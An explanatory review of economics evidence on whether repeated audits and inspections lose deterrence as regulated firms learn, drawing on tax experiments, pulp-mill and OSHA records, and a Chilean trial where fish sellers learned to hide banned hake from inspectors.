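# Whether repeated audits lose deterrence as regulated firms learn and adapt

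## How an audit deters, and how repetition could weaken it

An audit checks a firm's conduct, or its reports about that conduct, against a rule. An audit that includes a site visit is usually called an inspection. Tax offices audit returns, health departments inspect restaurant kitchens, supervisors stress-test banks, and companies hire accountants to examine their books. A check by a private body other than the firm or the regulator, such as an outside accountant, is a third-party audit. Audits help people find and correct errors. They also deter, because a firm that expects an auditor to catch a false report has a reason not to make one.

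Most audits recur, and a firm that has been through several has learned about the auditor. The question is whether audits still deter a firm once it has this knowledge. Economists have studied this question in markets, factories, tax offices and banks, and it now arises for third-party audits of AI developers' claims about the safety of their systems.

### The deterrence condition

The economic account of deterrence compares an offender's gain with the expected fine. Becker (1968), in *Crime and punishment*, treated the probability of catching and convicting an offender, and the size and form of the punishment, as choices for the government. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, trace the idea back to Jeremy Bentham in 1789 and show that a person who cares only about expected money commits the act if the gain exceeds the fine multiplied by the chance of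 having to pay it.

For audits it helps to split that chance in two. The audit probability is the chance that an auditor checks the firm, or one particular claim the firm makes, in a given period. The detection probability is the chance that the auditor, once there, finds the violation. The firm then reports honestly when

audit probability × detection probability × penalty ≥ gain from misreporting.

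Suppose a firm gains 100 from a false report. The probability of an audit is 0.2, the probability that an audit detects the violation is 0.5, and the penalty is 1,200. The expected penalty is 0.2 × 0.5 × 1,200 = 120, so the firm is better off reporting honestly. If the firm then learns to hide the violation in a way that halves the detection probability, the expected penalty falls to 0.2 × 0.25 × 1,200 = 60. Lying is now profitable if hiding the violation costs less than 40, even though the rule, the penalty and the number of audits haven't changed.

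A firm adapts when it changes its conduct or reporting in a way that lowers the expected penalty without removing the violation. For example, it can hide the violation, comply only during the week of the visit, or move the violation to an item that no auditor checks.

The regulator in the example could restore deterrence by raising the audit probability to one in three or the penalty to 2,000. Raising the penalty makes hiding more valuable, although it looks like the cheaper option. Halving the detection probability saves a lying firm 60 at the old penalty and 100 at the new one. Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, included such avoidance in a model of enforcement and concluded that the highest possible fine is not necessarily the best one. Jensen, Kvaloy and colleagues (2013) apply a similar argument to price-fixing cartels. In their model, a higher fine leads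 cartels to spend more on avoiding detection and can increase the overcharge to customers, though only where a leniency programme for cartel members is in force.

Under this condition, rare audits with a large penalty also deter as much as frequent audits with a small one. An audit probability of 0.02 with a penalty of 12,000 again gives 120, and Polinsky and Shavell show that, when offenders care only about expected money, the rare audits are the better policy because they reduce enforcement costs. The two policies are no longer equivalent once firms learn from audits, because the frequent audits give firms ten times as many chances to observe the auditor.

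### Why a known risk leaves nothing to learn

In the standard model of tax evasion (Allingham and Sandmo, 1972), the taxpayer already knows the audit rate, the penalty and every other quantity in the calculation. *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance* (Beer, Erard and colleagues, 2025) points out that an audit then brings no new information, so a taxpayer who knew the risk was one in ten has no reason to revise that figure after being audited.

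Kasper and Rablen (2023), in *Tax compliance after an audit*, run the model for two periods in a row. An honest taxpayer is exactly as wealthy after the audit as before and reports the same share of income next time. A taxpayer who pays a fine is poorer and reports more, because the model assumes that people grow more averse to risk as their wealth falls. This effect comes from the change in wealth and involves no learning. It disappears for a firm that considers only expected monetary gains and losses, so on these assumptions each later audit deters such a firm exactly as well as the first.

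Real firms do not know these numbers, and Polinsky and Shavell give several reasons why. Authorities may withhold the probability, perhaps hoping that people will overestimate it. It may also depend on secret selection rules, and people judge small probabilities badly. Firms therefore respond to the risk they perceive, which can lag behind the true risk. If they need a year or more to notice that a regulator has raised its audit rate from 10 to 15 percent, the extra audits add little deterrence in the meantime.

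The gap can also favour the regulator. If the firm in the example believes that the audit probability is 0.2 when it is really 0.1, it stays honest even though the true expected penalty is only 60. Buechel, Feess and Muehlheusser (2020) model a population in which some potential offenders know the true enforcement effort while others, the naïves, hold a fixed perception of it unless the authority reveals the real figure. When there are many naïves, the best policy is a low effort that they overestimate. But a firm that faces the same regulator every year can learn from experience, and each year without an audit is slight evidence that its estimate was too high. Repetition may therefore weaken the deterrence that depends on this overestimate.

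Learning can just as well increase compliance. Suppose a taxpayer knows only that the audit probability lies between 5 and 15 percent, with every value equally likely. The taxpayer's best estimate is 10 percent. After one audit, updating by Bayes' rule raises it to about 10.8 percent.

Kasper and Rablen tested almost exactly this situation in Vienna with 273 participants, who earned an income in each round, chose how much of it to report, and faced audits at a rate of about 10 percent. One group knew the rate and was reminded of it every round. A second group knew only the range in which the rate fell. In the third group, the experimenters audited the tenth of participants who had reported the least, so anyone audited could infer that most others were reporting more. In the round after an audit, compliance fell by 13.2 percentage points in the first group and by a statistically uncertain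 2.8 points in the second, but rose by 19.2 points in the third.

Participants' stated beliefs account for part of this. In the first group, the perceived risk of audit dropped by 4.3 points after an audit, although the actual risk had not changed. Researchers call this mistaken sense of safety the bomb-crater effect. In the second group, perceived risk dropped by 2.2 points, although the updating rule implies a small rise. The smaller drop shows that the second group did learn, but not enough to outweigh the misperception.

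The −13.2 figure needs care, however, because participants who had reported everything before the audit could not report more afterwards, and those who had reported nothing could not report less. When Kasper and Rablen removed the observations that these limits could distort, the first group's change became a rise of 7.3 points, and the fall in perceived risk shrank to 2.6 points. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an audit changes beliefs and that the selection rule matters a great deal, but weaker evidence that audits as such make people less honest.

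### What a firm can learn from the second audit, and the tenth

A firm that faces repeated audits can learn when auditors come, what they check, what they miss, and what happens after a finding. American mills could learn all four from water-pollution enforcement in the 1980s and 1990s. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance*, studied 217 large pulp and paper mills between 1988 and 1996. Inspectors had to discuss the plan of the visit with the plant's management before any monitoring. The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to choose plants by neutral criteria, such as location and the time since the last inspection, and could not choose purely at random.

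A schedule of that kind can undo deterrence without changing the average audit rate. If the auditor visits the firm from the example every fifth year, on a date the firm can foresee, the average audit probability is still 0.2. In the year of the visit, the expected penalty is 1 × 0.5 × 1,200 = 600, and the firm is honest. In the other four years, the expected penalty is zero, provided the violation leaves no trace by the time the auditor arrives, so the firm lies.

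Plant managers could also learn what the visits covered. In the lightest kind, which took less than a day, inspectors looked at the plant, its wastewater and the river. Mid-level visits examined the plant's own records and equipment. Only the most thorough, which took about a month, included samples that the regulator drew itself. Shimshack and Ward understood that about 40 percent of inspections involved some sampling or biological monitoring. After several visits, a manager would know which claims a given visit could test.

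A firm can see an audit's blind spots more easily than an outsider can, because it knows its own violations. If it broke the rule last year and the auditor reported no violation, the firm has learned something about the probability of detection that the auditor has not. After a few such years, the firm may estimate that probability better than the regulator does.

The mills in the sample recorded 423 violations of their discharge limits, and the authorities issued 24 fines averaging $48,000, or about $2,700 for each violation. Only eight of the 23 authorities fined anyone for these pollutants. A mill could judge strictness from its own state's record and conclude that a violation was cheap or, if the state had just issued a large fine, that it was expensive.

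A firm can also learn from an audit that the enforcer is weaker than it had feared. Kasper and Rablen note that later compliance could fall if penalties or the auditor's effectiveness turn out lower than expected. Beer and colleagues find a pattern partly consistent with this among self-employed Americans. Face-to-face tax audits raised the tax that people reported in later years. Postal audits lowered it by 3 percent in the first year and 6 percent in the second if they began before the taxpayer had filed the next return, but raised it by 26 percent if they began afterward. That increase is hard to reconcile with the idea that people had simply found the postal auditor ineffective. Beer and colleagues do not settle on a cause.

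### How repetition helps

Some violations are mistakes, and repeated audits should reduce those. One study that Kasper and Rablen review attributes better reporting after an audit to taxpayers' improved knowledge of tax law. Shimshack's review for the EPA, *Monitoring, Enforcement, & Environmental Compliance* (2007), collects similar evidence on firms, including a survey in which compliance was 28 percent higher among Danish livestock farmers who knew the rules well than among those who did not. Farmers who care about complying may also take more trouble to learn the rules, so the survey alone does not show that knowledge raised compliance. To support a causal link, Shimshack cites a later study in which facilities facing more complex rules broke them more often. Yearly audits that explain the rules and remind managers of them could plausibly raise compliance without any threat.

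The auditor also learns. After one audit, a tax office knows the taxpayer's affairs in detail and has a better idea of what an honest return should look like next year. Kasper and Rablen report that one British study explains the rise in reported income after audits this way. The detection probability in the condition therefore rises with repetition unless the firm's hiding improves faster.

Repeated audits also create a record of a firm's violations. Polinsky and Shavell observe that if the law punishes a second offence more heavily than the first, a firm caught today pays the present fine and also faces a higher penalty for any later violation. This adds to the penalty side of the condition, but only for a firm that expects further audits.

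A threat is easier to believe once the regulator has carried it out. Shimshack and Ward estimate that one additional fine cuts the statewide violation rate by about two-thirds in the following year. An additional inspection had a much smaller effect, and they detected no effect from formal orders and notices that carried no monetary penalty. On that evidence, fines account for most of the deterrence, and a long run of inspections without penalties would deter less.

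### Specific and general deterrence

The two-thirds figure covers mills that had paid no fine. Specific deterrence is the effect of an audit or penalty on the later conduct of the firm that received it. General deterrence is the effect of the threat on every firm subject to it, audited or not. In the paper industry, a fine deterred the other mills in the state almost as much as the mill that was fined, which Shimshack and Ward attribute to the regulator's reputation. *The Effectiveness of Environmental Monitoring and Enforcement* (Gray and Shimshack 2011) finds substantial effects of both kinds across the empirical literature on pollution.

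A study that compares audited firms with unaudited ones measures only specific deterrence, the effect of an audit on the firm audited. If audits also deter the unaudited firms, the comparison understates how effective they are. Researchers can therefore find that a tenth audit changes nothing at the audited firm even though the programme as a whole keeps the industry compliant. But if firms watch their neighbours closely enough for one fine to deter others across a state, they can presumably also learn from those neighbours that audits follow a predictable schedule or that an inspector is lenient. Shimshack also reports in his review that reputation effects tend to decay, though he classes this finding as suggested by the literature and not yet established.

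### Why falling findings prove little

Regulators usually judge an audit programme by what the auditors find. Suppose auditors carry out 200 audits in a year, 40 of the audited firms are in violation, and the auditors have a 0.5 probability of detecting each violation. They report 20 violations. Some years later, they carry out another 200 audits and report 10.

A count of 10 could mean that only 20 of the 200 firms now break the rule and the auditors detect violations as well as before. It could also mean that 40 firms still break the rule but have learned to hide it, cutting the detection probability to 0.25. Or the firms may have changed nothing while the auditors, bored or under pressure from clients, search half as carefully. Mixtures of the three can produce the same count. Findings per audit equal the share of violators multiplied by the detection probability, so audit data alone cannot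 separate the two.

An independent outcome measure can show why an audit's findings have fallen. It measures the firm's true conduct without relying on the audit under evaluation, for example through a pollution monitor that the plant does not control or a purchase by someone whom the seller takes for an ordinary customer. If it shows violations falling in step with findings, conduct has improved. If violations hold steady while findings fall, detection has got worse, because of either the firms or the auditors. A back-check, in which a second person repeats the auditor's measurement, can help distinguish the two. If a careful repeat of the same procedure finds what the auditor missed, the auditor was not looking hard enough. If the repeat also finds nothing but the independent measure still shows a violation, the firm has learned to get past the procedure.

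Measures this good are scarce, and Shimshack and Ward's study of paper mills lacked one. Its data on discharges came from monthly reports that the mills wrote themselves. A mill that feared a fine might have polluted less or only reported less, and underreporting would inflate the estimate of two-thirds. Shimshack and Ward looked for underreporting by testing whether mills reported higher discharges when an inspector was present. They found no significant difference, including in the year after a fine. They acknowledge that a mill could underreport and still pass this test if it quickly cut its discharges to its usual reported level when an inspector arrived. They write that the ideal test would be a secret, random check of the wastewater by the regulator, but the available data included no such checks.

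## What Chilean fish sellers learned from frequent and predictable inspections

Shimshack and Ward lacked a secret check, which is easier to arrange at a market stall because a researcher can pose as a customer. In *Slippery Fish*, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022) used such checks in Chile while government inspectors visited fish markets on schedules the researchers had randomised.

### The ban and the trial

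Low- and middle-income Chileans eat more Pacific hake than any other fish. Chile bans catching and selling hake every September, when it reproduces. The national fisheries service, Sernapesca, has trouble policing the fishers, who work at night from hundreds of scattered villages and have organised against restrictions. For the September 2015 ban, the agency focused its enforcement on sellers.

Most hake reaches consumers at *ferias*, outdoor markets that municipalities organise. Each group of sellers moves between several markets on fixed days, for instance one on Sundays and Wednesdays and another on Tuesdays and Fridays. The trial covered 106 of these groups, called circuits, in Chile's five central regions, excluding Santiago.

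Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak randomly chose 83 circuits for inspections. Two officials visited each market, searched every fish stall by their usual protocol, confiscated any illegal hake and fined the seller $200, about two weeks' earnings. The inspectors did not know about the study. Sellers had heard of the ban in earlier years, and the main change in 2015 was that officials enforced it regularly.

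A second randomisation determined where Sernapesca would run an information campaign, which used letters, 80,000 flyers and 3,000 posters to ask consumers to respect the ban. Of the 106 circuits, 41 had inspections only, 14 had the campaign only, 42 had both and nine had neither.

The researchers scheduled one visit a week for some of the inspected circuits and two for others. Independently of that, they kept some circuits on a consistent schedule, such as the same weekday at the same hour, and drew new days each week for the rest.

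To find out who was still selling hake, 29 trained shoppers made about 900 stall visits in September and asked for the fish even where none was on display. The shoppers were mostly women between 40 and 50, who resembled the usual customers, and they did not know which markets had inspections. Their visits gave an independent measure of whether a stall sold hake, but not of how much it had, because asking would have raised suspicion. A seller who cut sales from 25 fish to one therefore counts as unchanged.

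### How much hake disappeared

The estimates below are percentage-point changes in the chance that a shopper could buy hake, relative to markets without the treatment. Standard errors are in brackets, and a 95 percent confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate. The rows on scheduling and frequency combine circuits that had the campaign with those that did not.

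| Treatment | Fresh hake on display | Any hake, including hidden or "frozen" |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign only | −13.3 (6.6) | −13.1 (7.4) |
| Inspections only | −17.8 (8.2) | −13.0 (8.9) |
| Both | −17.9 (7.4) | −13.9 (9.4) |
| Inspections on a predictable schedule | | −6.0 (8.3) |
| Inspections on an unpredictable schedule | | −19.2 (9.4) |
| Inspections at high frequency | | −7.0 (9.5) |
| Inspections at low frequency | | −16.2 (9.0) |

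Inspections clearly reduced the hake that an inspector could see. When hidden and supposedly frozen fish are also counted, the interval for the effect runs from a fall of about 30 points to a rise of 4, so the trial can't rule out that inspections had no effect on hake sales on average. The researchers had hoped that informed customers would refuse the fish that sellers hid from inspectors, but adding the information campaign to the inspections made almost no difference.

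These figures are also smaller than the change in the comparison markets, where the availability of any hake fell by 36 points between the first week of September and the rest of the month. The markets that received only inspections started out about 9 points more likely to have hake than the comparison markets, a gap that chance can explain. According to the coefficients in the paper's appendix, they ended up about 4 points less likely to have it. Much of the 13-point effect therefore comes from adjusting for that initial gap, which is itself uncertain.

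Other evidence suggests that real sales did fall. In interviews after the ban, customers at comparison markets reported buying hake an average of 0.49 times in the previous month, and customers at markets that received only inspections reported 0.11 fewer purchases (standard error 0.05). Fishers who supplied at least one inspected circuit were 24 percentage points more likely than others to say they had earned less than in the previous September. Both groups had some reason to understate their dealings in banned fish, though the interviewers avoided asking about hake directly.

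### Hiding and freezing

Sellers found two ways around the inspectors. Some kept the hake out of sight, often in a cooler behind the price board, and sold it to people who asked. Others put it on ice and claimed to have bought it in August, before the ban. The September ban covered frozen hake too, but Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak found that inspectors were much less likely to fine a seller who made this claim.

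The claim was mostly false. Many sellers admitted to the shoppers that the fish was fresh, and stalls with a freezer were no more likely to offer frozen hake than stalls without one. Freezing also became more common in the second half of the month, when fish actually caught in August would have been harder to keep.

After the inspections began, 7.2 percent of sellers in the inspected circuits offered frozen hake and 3.2 percent sold hidden hake. The shoppers found neither practice in comparison markets more than 10 kilometres from any inspected market, or in markets where only the campaign had run. In comparison markets closer to an inspected circuit, about 4 percent of sellers hid or froze their hake, although no inspections were due in their own circuits. These sellers had apparently heard about the inspections and how to get past them.

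In early September, few of the stalls that still had hake hid or froze it. By the last week of the month, nearly 70 percent of those in inspected circuits did, and after a fourth visit virtually all did. Part of this rise could have come from open sellers giving up hake, which would make hiders a larger share of those still selling it. But hiding and freezing also rose as a share of all stalls, so some sellers must have taken them up, even as conduct improved in the same markets.

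The inspectors recorded illegal hake in their logbook at 11 percent of the stalls they inspected, about a third of the rate that the shoppers observed.

### A model of the seller's choice

To explain this pattern, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak model a seller who learns from each visit both how often inspectors come and how to avoid a fine when they do. The first lesson strengthens deterrence and the second weakens it.

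The seller starts with a belief about the daily chance of a visit, which the model describes by a Beta distribution with parameters α₀ and α₁. These work like imaginary past experience, with α₀ days on which an inspector came and α₁ days on which none did. After n days with Y visits, the perceived chance of a visit is

p = (α₀ + Y) / (α₀ + α₁ + n).

If α₀ = 2 and α₁ = 38, as in one of the researchers' simulations, the seller initially expects a visit on 5 percent of days. Five visits in the first ten days raise this to 7/50, or 14 percent, while three visits raise it to only 10 percent.

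The model represents the second kind of learning with g(Y), the chance that a seller who hides the fish escapes a fine during a visit. This chance rises with Y, the number of earlier visits to the seller, but never reaches 1. A seller who displays the fish openly during a visit is always fined. In the deterrence condition, p is the perceived audit probability and 1 − g is the detection probability for hidden fish.

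Each day the seller has three options. Selling hake earns a profit of v, the fine is Ω, and hiding costs c, for instance through lost customers.

- Selling openly is worth v − Ωp.
- Selling defensively, with the fish hidden or frozen, is worth v − Ωp(1 − g) − c.
- Selling no hake is worth zero.

Hiding the fish costs c and reduces the expected fine by Ωpg, so it is better than selling openly once p exceeds c/(Ωg). It is better than stopping as long as p is no higher than (v − c)/(Ω(1 − g)). The seller therefore displays the fish when p is below the first threshold, hides it when p is between the two, and stops selling it when p is above the second. If g is no greater than c/v, the seller never hides the fish and stops selling it once p exceeds v/Ω.

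Suppose that v = 10, Ω = 50 and c = 2, and that the seller expects a visit with probability 0.3. A beginner with g = 0.1 gains too little from hiding because g is below c/v = 0.2. Selling openly is worth 10 − 15 = −5 and hiding is worth 10 − 13.5 − 2 = −5.5, so the beginner stops selling. After more visits, g has risen to 0.6. The lower threshold is now 2/30, or about 0.07, and the upper one is 8/20 = 0.4. Hiding is worth 10 − 6 − 2 = 2, so the seller goes back to selling hake even though the perceived risk of a visit has not changed. The seller would still have returned if the extra visits had raised that risk to 0.35, which is below the upper threshold.

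The model makes the simplifying assumption that a seller who has stopped selling hake learns as much about the inspectors' blind spots from each visit as one who is hiding it.

### Fixed schedules

In the trial's clearest result, the availability of any hake fell by 19.2 points with unpredictable visits and by 6.0 points with predictable ones. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.036). The number of inspections cannot easily explain it, because inspectors visited each circuit about 2.7 times on average in the unpredictable group and 2.4 times in the predictable group.

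A seller who knows which day inspectors will come can sell hake at another market, and there is some evidence that sellers did this. In the second half of the month, sales fell by a further 9 points for each additional market in the circuit where inspectors had appeared, holding total visits constant. Sellers also became relatively more likely to offer hake on weekdays without visits. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak consider these patterns only suggestive, because Sernapesca chose which market in a circuit to visit, partly for its own convenience.

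In their model, unpredictable visits are the best policy only when the regulator has enough inspectors to make every market risky. For example, the experienced seller who stops only when the chance of a visit exceeds 0.4 might alternate between two markets. If the inspectors' capacity gives a combined visit probability of 0.9, splitting it equally puts 0.45 on each market and deters sales at both. If the combined probability is only 0.6, an equal split puts 0.3 on each and deters no sales in the long run, while concentrating all visits on one market stops sales there.

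A trial in the Indian state of Rajasthan also suggests that predictable enforcement is less effective. Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, in *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (2017), randomised whether police kept a drink-driving checkpoint at the best location or rotated it among three, and how often they ran it. Rotating checkpoints reduced night-time accidents by about 17 percent, while fixed ones had no significant effect. A driver who knows where the checkpoint is can take another road, much as a fish seller who knows when inspectors will come can wait for another market day. The trial strengthens the evidence from Chile because it measured accidents, which drivers could hardly hide even if police missed some drunk drivers. Published monitoring calendars give factories a similar advantage.

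### Fewer visits

Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak also conclude that frequent inspections backfired, because sellers learned to evade sooner. An earlier version of the paper, *Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak 2019), links this to Okat's (2016) theory that an auditor can deter fraud better by auditing less often, since each audit gives the other side a chance to study the method. If this is right, a regulator should skip some audits even when they cost nothing.

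The weekly data are consistent with sellers learning to adapt to inspections. Early in the month, sellers on circuits with frequent and infrequent visits sold similar amounts of hake, but by the end those with frequent visits were selling more. The first few visits also reduced sales more than later ones did, especially where the schedule was predictable.

But the evidence is too imprecise to support that conclusion. The difference between the two frequencies is 9.2 points with a p-value of 0.280, which implies a 95 percent interval from roughly 26 points in favour of fewer visits to 7 or 8 points in favour of more. If 9.2 points is the true difference, a trial would need between six and seven times as many circuits to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. The shoppers also could not visit sellers who closed their stalls during the month, and when Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak count those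 sellers as not selling hake, the difference shrinks to 5.6 points.

The difference in visits between the groups also departed slightly from the plan. Circuits in the high-frequency group received about four visits over the month, and those in the low-frequency group about 1.4. More than a third of the low-frequency circuits had no recorded visit, although inspectors may have failed to log some. The low-frequency circuits may have done better because a rare visit and rumours of others frighten sellers without teaching them much, or they may have done better by luck.

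The model doesn't settle the matter either, because it allows more frequent visits to strengthen or weaken deterrence in the short run. In the researchers' simulation, the chance of escaping a fine jumps from 8 percent after five visits to 62 percent after seven. Sellers visited every other day reach that point around day 12, and those visited three times in ten days reach it around day 20. Frequent visits deter less between days 12 and 24, when the sellers visited more often have learned to hide and the others are still learning.

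After that, the order reverses. Both groups eventually learn the true visit rate and become as good at hiding fish as they ever will, so the group facing more visits sells less. In the worked example, an experienced seller hides the fish when the true rate is 0.3 and stops selling it when the rate is 0.5. In the model, holding back visits delays evasion, and the only advantage of keeping them infrequent permanently is that it is cheaper. A regulator that will deal with the same firms for twenty years should therefore be wary of a result from the first three weeks.

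Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak registered the trial before they had any data, but they did not specify the tests of the learning model in advance. The paper has apparently not appeared in a journal, and the latest version seems to be from July 2022. Gonzalez Lira's author page on RePEc, an index of economics research, lists the study only as a series of working papers, and his CV still listed it as work in progress in 2024 (Gonzalez Lira 2024). The lack of journal publication does not count against the data, but referees might well have asked for a more cautious statement about inspection frequency.

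### What each saved fish cost

The inspections cost about $62,900 and the campaign about $16,200. To compare them, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak assumed that a typical stall has 25 hake a day and that catches fall in proportion to the drop in the share of stalls offering hake. On those assumptions, the campaign cost $4.98 for each hake saved and the inspections $6.05. Unpredictable inspections cost $4.51 per hake saved, including a 10 percent allowance for keeping inspectors on call, while predictable ones cost $13.11. Low-frequency inspections cost the least, at $4.13, and high-frequency inspections cost $17.79.

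These figures are as uncertain as the estimated effects they are based on. The confidence interval for the low-frequency programme runs from saving a hake for about $2 to saving none, so the trial's results are too imprecise to rank the three cheapest options. The gap between predictable and unpredictable inspections is more reliable because the difference in sales behind it is statistically significant.

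Chile's government expanded the information campaign the following year and ran similar ones for three other species, because it thought sellers might find more ways around inspections and Sernapesca would have to keep redesigning them. The campaign lowered the seller's profit v by reducing demand, which sellers could not avoid by evading inspectors. However, the estimate of its effect also has a wide margin of error, and such a campaign needs customers who can recognise the violation and care about it.

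### When officials make the loophole

In the hake trial, inspectors accepted sellers' false claims that their hake was frozen fish from August. The sellers were therefore learning, in part, what inspectors would excuse. The law already allowed fines for selling frozen hake, and imposing them would have made this excuse useless without changing the number or timing of visits.

Officials contributed more to the failure of a programme in Udaipur, a district of Rajasthan. Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster (2008), in *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse*, evaluated the programme, in which a non-governmental organisation recorded whether nurses were present at public health centres and the government punished the worst absentees. Attendance improved markedly at first, but the local health administration then let nurses claim more and more exempt days, and after eighteen months the programme had no effect.

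The nurses did not need to hide their absences, because the administration could remove the consequences even when monitors recorded the absences correctly. Deterrence weakened because the penalty shrank, not because detection became less likely, so a random monitoring timetable would not have helped. Deterrence also took far longer than a month to decay fully, and evaluators who stopped after one season would have reported a success.

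### From market stalls to large firms

Like large firms, the sellers in Chile weighed profit against a fine, noticed where the inspectors did not look, and copied their neighbours. Other features of the trial are specific to small traders and a short ban.

Knowing the inspection timetable was so useful to the sellers because a fish that a customer takes home at noon leaves no evidence for an inspector who comes the next day. The same should hold for a factory whose discharge washes downstream within hours. Knowing the audit date is less help to a company with a false entry in its accounts, because the company has to keep that entry consistent with bank statements and invoices for years.

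The sellers were also new to regular enforcement, expected few visits and knew little about how to get past them. A large firm that has dealt with the same regulator for decades has probably done most of this learning already, so the period when fewer audits might work better would be over, unless a new rule or a new kind of test means the firm has to start learning again.

A firm's size could speed up learning or make evasion harder. A large firm can hire former inspectors and compare notes across many sites, so it may learn from a single audit what took a fish seller four visits. But hiding a violation at a large firm usually involves more people than at a fish stall, and any of them can report it. The hake trial provides no evidence on which effect is stronger.

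The inspectors had no time to adapt. They followed the same search protocol throughout the month, and in the model they always do. If they had started opening the coolers behind the price boards, the value of g that sellers had built up would have dropped. Over several years both sides would adjust, and a trial running from one September to the next could have measured which side gained. The researchers sent shoppers back in March 2016, outside the ban, and found no stall selling hidden fish. This confirms that sellers had hidden the hake because of the ban, but it doesn't show whether they still knew how to get past the inspectors when the ban returned.

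## First and later workplace safety inspections in the United States

The hake trial followed sellers through a single month of enforcement. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US agency that sets and enforces workplace safety rules, has inspected workplaces since 1971, and its records cover decades of visits. Economists have used these records to ask whether a second visit to a plant achieves less than the first, and whether the whole programme has weakened over time. These questions are easy to confuse because both involve inspections that seem to achieve less than they used to.

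### What a visit involves

OSHA enforces workplace safety rules itself in 29 states, and the other 21 run their own programmes. Most inspections are either programmed or prompted by a complaint. For programmed inspections in manufacturing, OSHA long drew plants at random from industries with high injury rates. These inspections often cover the whole plant, whereas complaint inspections usually cover only the hazard a worker or union reported.

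OSHA's fines were low in the early years. *Are OSHA Health Inspections Effective?* (Gray and Jones, 1990) reports average fines between 1977 and 1980 of $276 for a serious violation, $395 for a repeat violation and $3,361 for a wilful one. OSHA also left a plant out of the random draw for two years after a comprehensive inspection, so a manager who knew the rule could count on having no programmed inspection in that time. Inspectors could still visit if a worker complained, or to check that the plant had fixed the problems they had found.

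### The first visit and the second

The largest study of repeated visits covers 549,398 inspections of manufacturing plants between 1972 and 2006. In *The role of inspection sequence in compliance with the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration's standards*, Ko, Mendeloff and Gray (2010) found that inspectors cited 28 to 48 percent fewer violations at the second inspection than at the first, and that the number fell much more slowly after that. They found the same pattern in each of the four sub-periods they examined, controlling for inspection type, industry, plant size and year.

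Gray and Jones studied health inspections, which deal with hazards such as dust and toxic chemicals. Their main sample contained 35,427 inspections between 1972 and 1983 at 12,592 plants that had at least two. They compared each plant with its own record at earlier visits, because the plants OSHA inspected frequently tended to have more violations to begin with. Inspectors cited an average of 2.5 violations per visit. In the best-fitting statistical model, the first visit reduced later citations by about 1.8, the second and third by 0.15 each, and the fourth by 0.01.

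Another of their models gives reductions of 1.9, 1.0, 0.4 and 0.2. The first visit produced the largest reduction in these models, but the estimated reduction from the second is either about half as large or less than a tenth as large, depending on the model.

Some of the drop in violations after the first inspection may be a statistical artefact. OSHA was more likely to return to plants where the first inspection found many violations. A plant's count can be unusually high partly by chance, and the next count will then tend to be lower even if the inspection changed nothing. Comparing each plant with itself over time doesn't remove this problem.

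### Diminishing returns and lost deterrence

Even a real drop of this kind does not mean that inspections have lost their deterrent effect. Returns can diminish because earlier visits have already dealt with most of what a visit can fix. Deterrence is lost when the threat of a visit restrains the firm less than it once did, for instance because the firm has learned to hide violations or no longer fears the fine.

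Suppose a plant starts with ten violations. Each inspector finds half of those present, the plant fixes whatever the inspector cites, and two new violations arise before the next visit.

| Visit | Violations present | Violations cited | Fall in citations since the last visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 5 | |
| Second | 7 | 3.5 | 30% |
| Third | 5.5 | 2.75 | 21% |
| Fourth | 4.75 | 2.4 | 14% |

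Citations eventually settle at two per visit. Each visit still removes half of the violations present, and without visits the plant would gain two more violations in every interval. But an evaluator who looked only at the change from one visit to the next would conclude that inspections had stopped working. In this example, the plant hides nothing and the inspectors search equally well every time.

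Citation counts alone cannot rule out that plants have learned to hide their violations instead, but two other findings make this less likely to be the main explanation.

Inspectors took air samples to measure workers' exposure to toxic substances. Gray and Jones found that the number of samples over the legal limit also fell most after the first visit, by about 0.4 from an average of 0.76 per inspection. Dust in the air is harder for a plant to hide than a missing record, although the plant may be able to slow production while the inspector is there. The samples are an incomplete measure. At the two offices where Gray and Jones and other researchers checked, inspectors took samples in only about half of health inspections and entered only about half of those into the national database.

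Violations also returned slowly. Ko and colleagues found that citations rose with each year since the previous inspection, but by only about 15 percent in total over five years. If plants had complied only because they feared another programmed visit, violations should have risen sharply during the two years when no such visit was due.

A plant that has bought a machine guard or a ventilation system saves little by removing it, so it may keep complying after the threat of inspection has faded. A fish seller who complies by not selling hake, by contrast, gives up that profit every day. Lasting improvement at a factory is therefore weak evidence that the threat still works, and a smaller improvement at the second inspection is weak evidence that it has stopped working.

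The first inspection may also work for reasons largely unrelated to expected fines. In *Inside the Black Box*, Mendeloff and Gray (2005) describe a behavioural model in which inspections reduce injuries by making managers pay more attention to safety. Gray and Jones similarly suggest that firms learn from early inspections what the rules require, and that these inspections may shock managers. Neither effect is easy to repeat with managers who already know the rules and have had the shock.

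### Violations that come back

Total citations can fall while a plant keeps breaking the same few rules. Mendeloff, Gray and colleagues (2021), in *The re-occurrence of violations in occupational safety and health administration inspections*, examined 23,499 inspections in which OSHA had cited a serious violation of at least one of 91 common standards. They checked whether inspectors cited the plant again for violating the same standard during the next ten years.

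Across all later inspections, the median standard had a recurrence rate of 4.0 percent. But many of those inspections covered only part of the plant, and safety specialists seldom cite health standards. When Mendeloff and colleagues counted only programmed inspections of the matching type, the median rose to 7.6 percent. The general machine-guarding rule had the highest rate, 35.9 percent, though inspectors may have cited a different machine the second time. The dust exposure limit had a rate of 30.9 percent.

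These rates also leave out violations that the later inspector missed. In an earlier study by Mendeloff, a panel of inspectors estimated that an inspection would detect more than 80 percent of machine-guarding violations but only 20 to 50 percent of most other kinds. At detection rates of 20 to 50 percent, a recorded recurrence rate of 7.6 percent corresponds to a true rate of 15 to 38 percent. The true rate is probably nearer the lower end, since inspectors read a plant's file before they visit and may look harder for violations already in it.

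Contrary to what simple deterrence would predict, standards that had drawn a higher fine in the first safety inspection were more likely to be cited again, by 20 to 30 percent in programmed and complaint visits. The fines may have failed to deter, but Mendeloff and colleagues think inspectors may have looked more closely for the violations they considered serious.

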